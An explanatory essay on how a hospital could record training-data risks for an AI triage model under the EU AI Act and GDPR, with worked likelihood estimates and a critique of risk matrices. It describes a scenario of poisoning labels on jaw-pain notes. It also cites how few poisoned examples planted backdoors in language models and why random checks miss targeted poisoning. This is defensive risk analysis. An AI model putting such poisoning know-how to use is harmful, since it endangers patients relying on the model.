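The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the rules on data as amended in July 2026. Developers of high-risk systems must have data management that covers where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, what it is supposed to measure and what is missing from it. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for its purpose. The Commission's summary omits the qualification and describes the data simply as free of errors, a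 standard that no set of 12,000 hand-labelled notes would meet. Under the actual wording, the hospital can record the error rate it measured, how it measured it, and why it couldn't reasonably reduce the rate further.

Article 10 covers both accidental and deliberate errors. The European Commission's *Article 15* treats the two separately, with one paragraph on errors and faults and another on attacks. The paragraph on attacks, 15(5), requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality, so a register entry that lists only preventive controls may fall short.

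Article 15(5) also requires systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their vulnerabilities. Read narrowly, this sentence doesn't cover the contractor's staff, because they have permission to write labels. But the list of specific attacks in the same paragraph isn't limited to unauthorised third parties, and it includes any attempt to manipulate the training data. The hospital shouldn't rely on the narrow reading to leave insiders out of its register.

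Some developers will be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. They would still need the evidence about labels that Article 10 requires.

Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and argue that robustness and cybersecurity both demand resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. They also note that training data can change a model's outputs unexpectedly, with or without an adversary. This supports listing attacks and accidents side by side when they affect the same data, with the cause recorded in a separate field.

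The hospital may not need a separate register for AI. The Omnibus lets companies that already have risk and quality management systems under product laws assess AI risks within them where appropriate. By 1 August 2027, the Commission has to publish guidelines on how to do this.

Voluntary standards add detail. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, including a process for assessing and treating risks. Organisations can seek certification against it. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI, was still a draft in 2025, and NIST issued its Cyber AI Profile as a preliminary draft in December 2025.

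### When altered data is a data breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach more broadly than the usual sense of stolen or exposed data. According to UODO's *What is a personal data breach?*, a page from Poland's data protection authority, the definition covers any security failure, whether accidental or unlawful, that leads to personal data being lost, destroyed, altered, or seen or shared without permission. Guichet.lu's *Personal data breach*, from the Luxembourg government, divides breaches into confidentiality, integrity and availability breaches, and notes that one incident can be all three.

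Poisoning can therefore be a data breach in law even if nobody outside the hospital sees a single record. UODO sets three conditions. The incident must concern personal data that the organisation handles, it must lead to one of the results in the definition, and it must come from a violation of security rules. Different kinds of tampering and error meet these conditions to different degrees:

- A supervisor at the contractor changes correct labels to false ones. A label such as "can wait" on an identifiable patient's note is personal data, and the supervisor has altered it against the rules. This is probably a breach.
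- A labeller writes a false label in the first place. The effect on the model is the same, but there was no earlier label to alter, so it is less clear that the definition applies.
- A faulty import attaches labels to the wrong patients. Accidental alteration counts, but UODO's third condition leaves room to argue about whether a programming error violates a security rule.
- An outsider plants a document about nobody in particular on a public website, and the company that built the hospital's base model trains on it. No personal data has changed, so this isn't a personal data breach.

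*Personal data breaches*, from the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, states that organisations must document breaches and report some of them. Under *Article 33 Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, the hospital must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The contractor must tell the hospital without undue delay.

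Article 33 refers to risks to people in general, so the hospital should consider later patients as well as the one whose label somebody changed before deciding that it has nothing to report. A poisoned label could easily look harmless, because doctors treat that patient from the medical record and may never see the training copy. But a later patient may wait too long for care because the model was trained on the wrong label.

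These rules may change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on simplifying them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council wants organisations to report only breaches likely to result in a high risk, within 96 hours. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position. Until a new law applies, the hospital's register should keep the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold.

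### Three entries for the triage model

The table shows how the hospital might record one risk of each kind. The figures are invented. Likelihoods are per year, and the first likelihood and impact apply before the planned control is in place.

| Field | Poisoning | Breach | Accidental corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A supervisor at the contractor takes a bribe | A criminal steals a contractor's password | An export program shifts a column |
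| Event | The supervisor changes labels on notes that mention jaw pain to "can wait" | The criminal copies 12,000 notes | Labels end up on the wrong notes |
| Consequence | Some heart attack patients wait too long | Patients' health details become public | The model misjudges patients of many kinds |
| Likelihood | 0.025–4.5% | 2–10% | 6–46% |
| Impact | €0.5–5 million | €1–3 million | €50,000–500,000 |
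| Owner | Head of the model team | Manager of the contract | Head of data engineering |
| Planned control | A nurse relabels samples for dangerous symptoms | The contractor deletes each month's notes after delivery | Staff check 20 notes with known labels in every import |
| Residual likelihood | 0.005–2.5% | 2–10% | 3–26% |
| Residual impact | €0.5–5 million | €0.2–0.5 million | €50,000–100,000 |
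| Breach under the GDPR? | Probably | Yes | Possibly |

Financial loss is only part of the impact. A heart attack patient whose care is delayed may die, and a hospital would normally record harm to patients on a separate scale so that a death with little financial cost doesn't rank below an expensive event that harms nobody.

All three entries concern the same notes and the same contractor, but each has different controls. Deleting old notes doesn't address false labels, and the nurse can't prevent theft. If the hospital had written a single entry called "training data risk", it could have adopted one of these controls and marked the whole entry as treated.

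The owners can see from the last row when they have to involve the hospital's data protection officer. Without that row, the head of data engineering might treat a faulty import as a purely technical problem and miss the 72-hour deadline.

### Where the likelihoods come from

The hospital has the best evidence for the accident. Suppose its records show 4 faulty imports among 200 similar ones, a rate of 2%. At that rate, the chance of at least one faulty import in 12 months is:

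> 1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5%

Four faults are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval based on that count runs from about 0.55% to 5% per import, which gives 6–46% per year.

The hospital can also calculate how well the planned check would work. Suppose that 20% of patients are urgent and an import attaches every label to the wrong note. A note with a known label would still match by chance 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The chance that all 20 known notes match is 0.68²⁰, or less than 1 in 2,000, so the check would almost certainly catch the fault. If the import puts only 1% of the labels on the wrong notes, the check would catch it only about 6% of the time, partly because most of those labels would still match by chance. Two of the four past faults affected whole imports and two affected a few records. The hospital therefore halves its estimate of the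 fault rate and assumes that the remaining faults will be small.

The hospital relies on other people's records to estimate the likelihood of the breach. The 2–10% might come from an insurer's figures for firms of the contractor's size, adjusted after a security audit of the contractor. The planned control leaves this likelihood unchanged because it doesn't make a password harder to steal. It lowers the impact, since a thief would find at most one month's notes. The residual impact is still more than a twelfth of the original because some costs, such as lawyers and investigators, hardly depend on the number of patients.

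For poisoning, nobody has comparable records. The hospital can break the likelihood into three steps:

> P(poisoning) = P(attempt) × P(checks miss it) × P(model learns it)

- **Attempt:** 0.1–5% a year. This is a guess, informed only by what the hospital knows about the contractor and about who might gain.
- **Checks miss it:** 50–90%. The hospital can measure this by slipping false labels into a test batch and counting how many its staff find.
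- **Model learns it:** 50–100%. The hospital can measure this too, by training a test copy of the model on the false labels. Suppose that 1% of the notes, or 120, mention jaw pain. In the experiments on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a simple backdoor, so 120 could well be enough here.

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives 0.025%, and multiplying the high ends gives 4.5%, which is 180 times as large. A factor of 50 in that difference comes from the guess about how likely an attempt is. More testing would narrow the ranges for the other two steps, but not for this one.

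The 20 known notes would be a poor defence against the supervisor because, if the hospital picks them at random, there is an 82% chance that none mentions jaw pain. The nurse's samples work better because the hospital chooses them by symptom. If jaw pain is on the nurse's list, she should notice quickly that its labels are wrong. The checks would still miss an attacker who picks a symptom that isn't on the list, so the hospital puts the chance that they miss the attack at 10–50%.

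Each entry also needs a trigger for reopening it. For poisoning, this could be a new contractor, a change in who can edit labels, or a retrained model that treats one symptom differently. For the breach, it could be any security incident at the contractor, even one that seems unrelated to the notes.

### A tolerance expressed as a percentage

Many organisations set a tolerance, the amount of a risk they are willing to accept. Even a tolerance of 0.1% bad data would have allowed 260 million poisoned tokens in the training data of the largest model in the 2025 pretraining experiment, which learned from 260 billion tokens. That is about 600 times as many as the 250 documents that created a backdoor in that model, which contained about 420,000 tokens.

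The same percentage has the opposite effect on a small dataset. For the hospital's 12,000 notes, 0.1% is 12 notes, well below the number the fine-tuning experiments needed. So a single percentage limit for the whole pipeline would be strictest for the hospital's own notes and loosest for the base model's pretraining data, which the hospital can't inspect.

A limit on the number of poisoned items would be better, but 250 isn't a safe limit either, because some attacks need far fewer. The hospital also can't count poisoned notes it hasn't found, so it has to set its tolerance for something it can measure, such as how many planted false labels its checks may miss.

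Percentages make more sense for random errors, as long as the hospital checks that the errors are spread out. A 1% error rate could mean 120 scattered mistakes or 120 wrong labels that are all about jaw pain.

### Counting linked events as independent

Suppose the criminal who steals the contractor's password could also edit labels. The hospital estimates a 6% chance of such an intrusion each year, at a cost of €2 million. It expects 5% of intruders to tamper with the labels, which would cost a further €3 million. The annual chance of tampering by an intruder is therefore 0.3% (6% × 5%).

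If the register lists the intrusion and the tampering as unrelated risks, an analyst might multiply 6% by 0.3% and put the chance of both in one year at 0.018%, or about once in 5,600 years. But this tampering can't happen without an intrusion, so the true chance of both is 0.3%, or about once in 330 years. A hospital that relied on the lower figure and kept €2 million in reserve would think that losing €5 million in one year was almost impossible, when it is about 17 times as likely as that figure indicates.

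The expected annual loss is €129,000 either way (€120,000 for the intrusion and €9,000 for the tampering), so an organisation that only adds up expected losses would never notice the mistake. But the mistake matters for decisions about reserves and insurance, which depend on losses in the worst years.

Another mistake, entering the 5% as an annual likelihood, does change the expected loss from tampering. The 5% is the chance of tampering once an intruder is inside. Treating it as an annual figure raises the expected loss from €9,000 to €150,000, and the hospital could spend money on label checks that it should have spent on passwords.

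The hospital can easily avoid both mistakes if the tampering entry refers to the intrusion entry and records the likelihood of tampering as "5% of intrusions". The link also shows the full value of a control. Halving the number of intrusions saves €60,000 a year on the breach and €4,500 on the tampering. If the hospital treats the entries as independent, it will probably count only the €60,000.

The entry for the bribed supervisor stays separate because the supervisor doesn't need to break in, so better passwords wouldn't reduce that risk.

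### A score without a base rate

A base rate is how often something happens in a comparable group, such as fires per thousand hospitals per year. Many registers replace the likelihood with a score from 1 to 5. Suppose the hospital uses these bands:

| Score | Likelihood per year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Below €100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | €100,000–1 million |
| 3 | 1–5% | €1–5 million |
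| 4 | 5–20% | €5–20 million |
| 5 | Above 20% | Above €20 million |

The range for poisoning, 0.025–4.5%, covers scores 1, 2 and 3. The ordinary midpoint is about 2.3%, which scores 3. The geometric midpoint is about 0.3%, which scores 2. It suits a range this wide because both ends of the range differ from it by the same factor. The score therefore depends partly on which midpoint the analyst chose, and the register wouldn't show this.

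A register may show a score of 2 for both a fire, based on decades of insurance records, and a poisoning attack, based on a short meeting. The two scores look equally certain, so a reader can't tell that the second is a guess.

The base rate of attacks can be above zero even when none have been confirmed. A common statistical rule is that if nothing has happened in n years of observation, the annual rate is probably below 3/n. If 300 hospitals had each run a similar model for a year without a confirmed attack, the rate would probably be below 1%. But the rule assumes that the hospitals would have noticed an attack. If they would detect only one in ten, the limit rises to 10%, which is above the top of the hospital's own range and so doesn't narrow it.

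The hospital should therefore record the range, and state whether each part of it comes from counting, testing or guessing. It can then ask how likely an attempt would have to be for the planned control to be worth its cost. Suppose the nurse's checks cost €3,000 a year, reduce the chance that an attack gets through from 70% to 30%, and an attack that gets through has a 75% chance of working and costs €2 million. If a is the annual chance of an attempt, the checks save:

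> a × (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.75 × €2 million = a × €600,000

They pay for themselves if a, the probability of an attempt, is above 0.5%, or 1 in 200. The hospital still has to guess whether an attempt is more likely than that, but it doesn't need an exact figure. The nurse will also find honest labelling mistakes, which may justify the cost even if nobody tries to poison the data.

This doesn't work for every control. If a control cost €30,000 a year and still saved the same amount per attack, the hospital would need to put the chance of an attempt at 5%, the top of its range, to justify it. Most managers would probably decline, and the register should record that they based the decision on a guess.

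### Should the hospital use a risk matrix?

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. Each risk goes into a cell, and the cell's colour or score determines its priority. Many organisations multiply the likelihood and impact scores, so a risk with 2 for likelihood and 3 for impact scores 6.

In the best-known criticism, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that matrices give the same rating to very different risks and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also argued that they can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that frequent risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare.

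The hospital's bands show how the first two problems arise. A 0.1% chance of losing €1 million and a 1% chance of losing €5 million fall at opposite corners of the same cell, although their expected losses are €1,000 and €50,000. A 1.1% chance of losing €1.1 million scores 9 (3 × 3), while a 4.5% chance of losing €900,000 scores 6 (3 × 2). The lower-scoring risk has more than three times the expected loss, €40,500 against €12,100.

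Cox's point about negative correlation is a particular concern here because the hospital's risks roughly follow that pattern. Faulty imports are common and fairly cheap, while poisoning is rare and potentially very expensive.

The matrix ranks the risks in the three entries correctly. The table uses the geometric midpoint of each range before the planned controls are applied.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Matrix score | Expected annual loss |
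|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 4.5% | €1.7 million | 9 | €77,000 |
| Accidental corruption | 17% | €160,000 | 8 | €27,000 |
| Poisoning | 0.3% | €1.6 million | 6 | €5,300 |

But the scores make the three risks look much closer in size than they are. The breach scores one and a half times as high as poisoning, while its expected loss is about fifteen times as large. A manager who divided a budget in proportion to the scores would give poisoning 26% of the money, though it accounts for only about 5% of the expected loss.

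The expected losses are also uncertain. Poisoning would cost €225,000 a year at the high ends of its ranges and only €125 at the low ends. A figure of €5,300 looks like a measurement, and a board may trust it more than a score of 6. The best argument for keeping the matrix is that its scores are visibly rough. A matrix is also quick to fill in, and a ward manager who would never estimate a probability can often say whether something is more likely than a flood. The hospital has to compare AI risks with fires, strikes and drug shortages, and its board probably already reads all of these on the same grid.

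These are good reasons to use the matrix for sorting and reporting, but they don't answer Cox's objection to using it to allocate money. Rough categories mostly hide the guesswork in an estimate rather than remove it, and they add errors at the boundaries between bands.

The hospital can keep the grid and avoid some of these problems by drawing each risk as a box that covers its whole range. Accidental corruption would span likelihoods 4 to 5 and poisoning 1 to 3, and each would cover two impact bands. The board would then see that poisoning's position is uncertain. Before approving anything that costs a significant amount, such as the nurse's checks, the hospital should go back to the ranges and work out what it would have to believe for the spending to be worthwhile.
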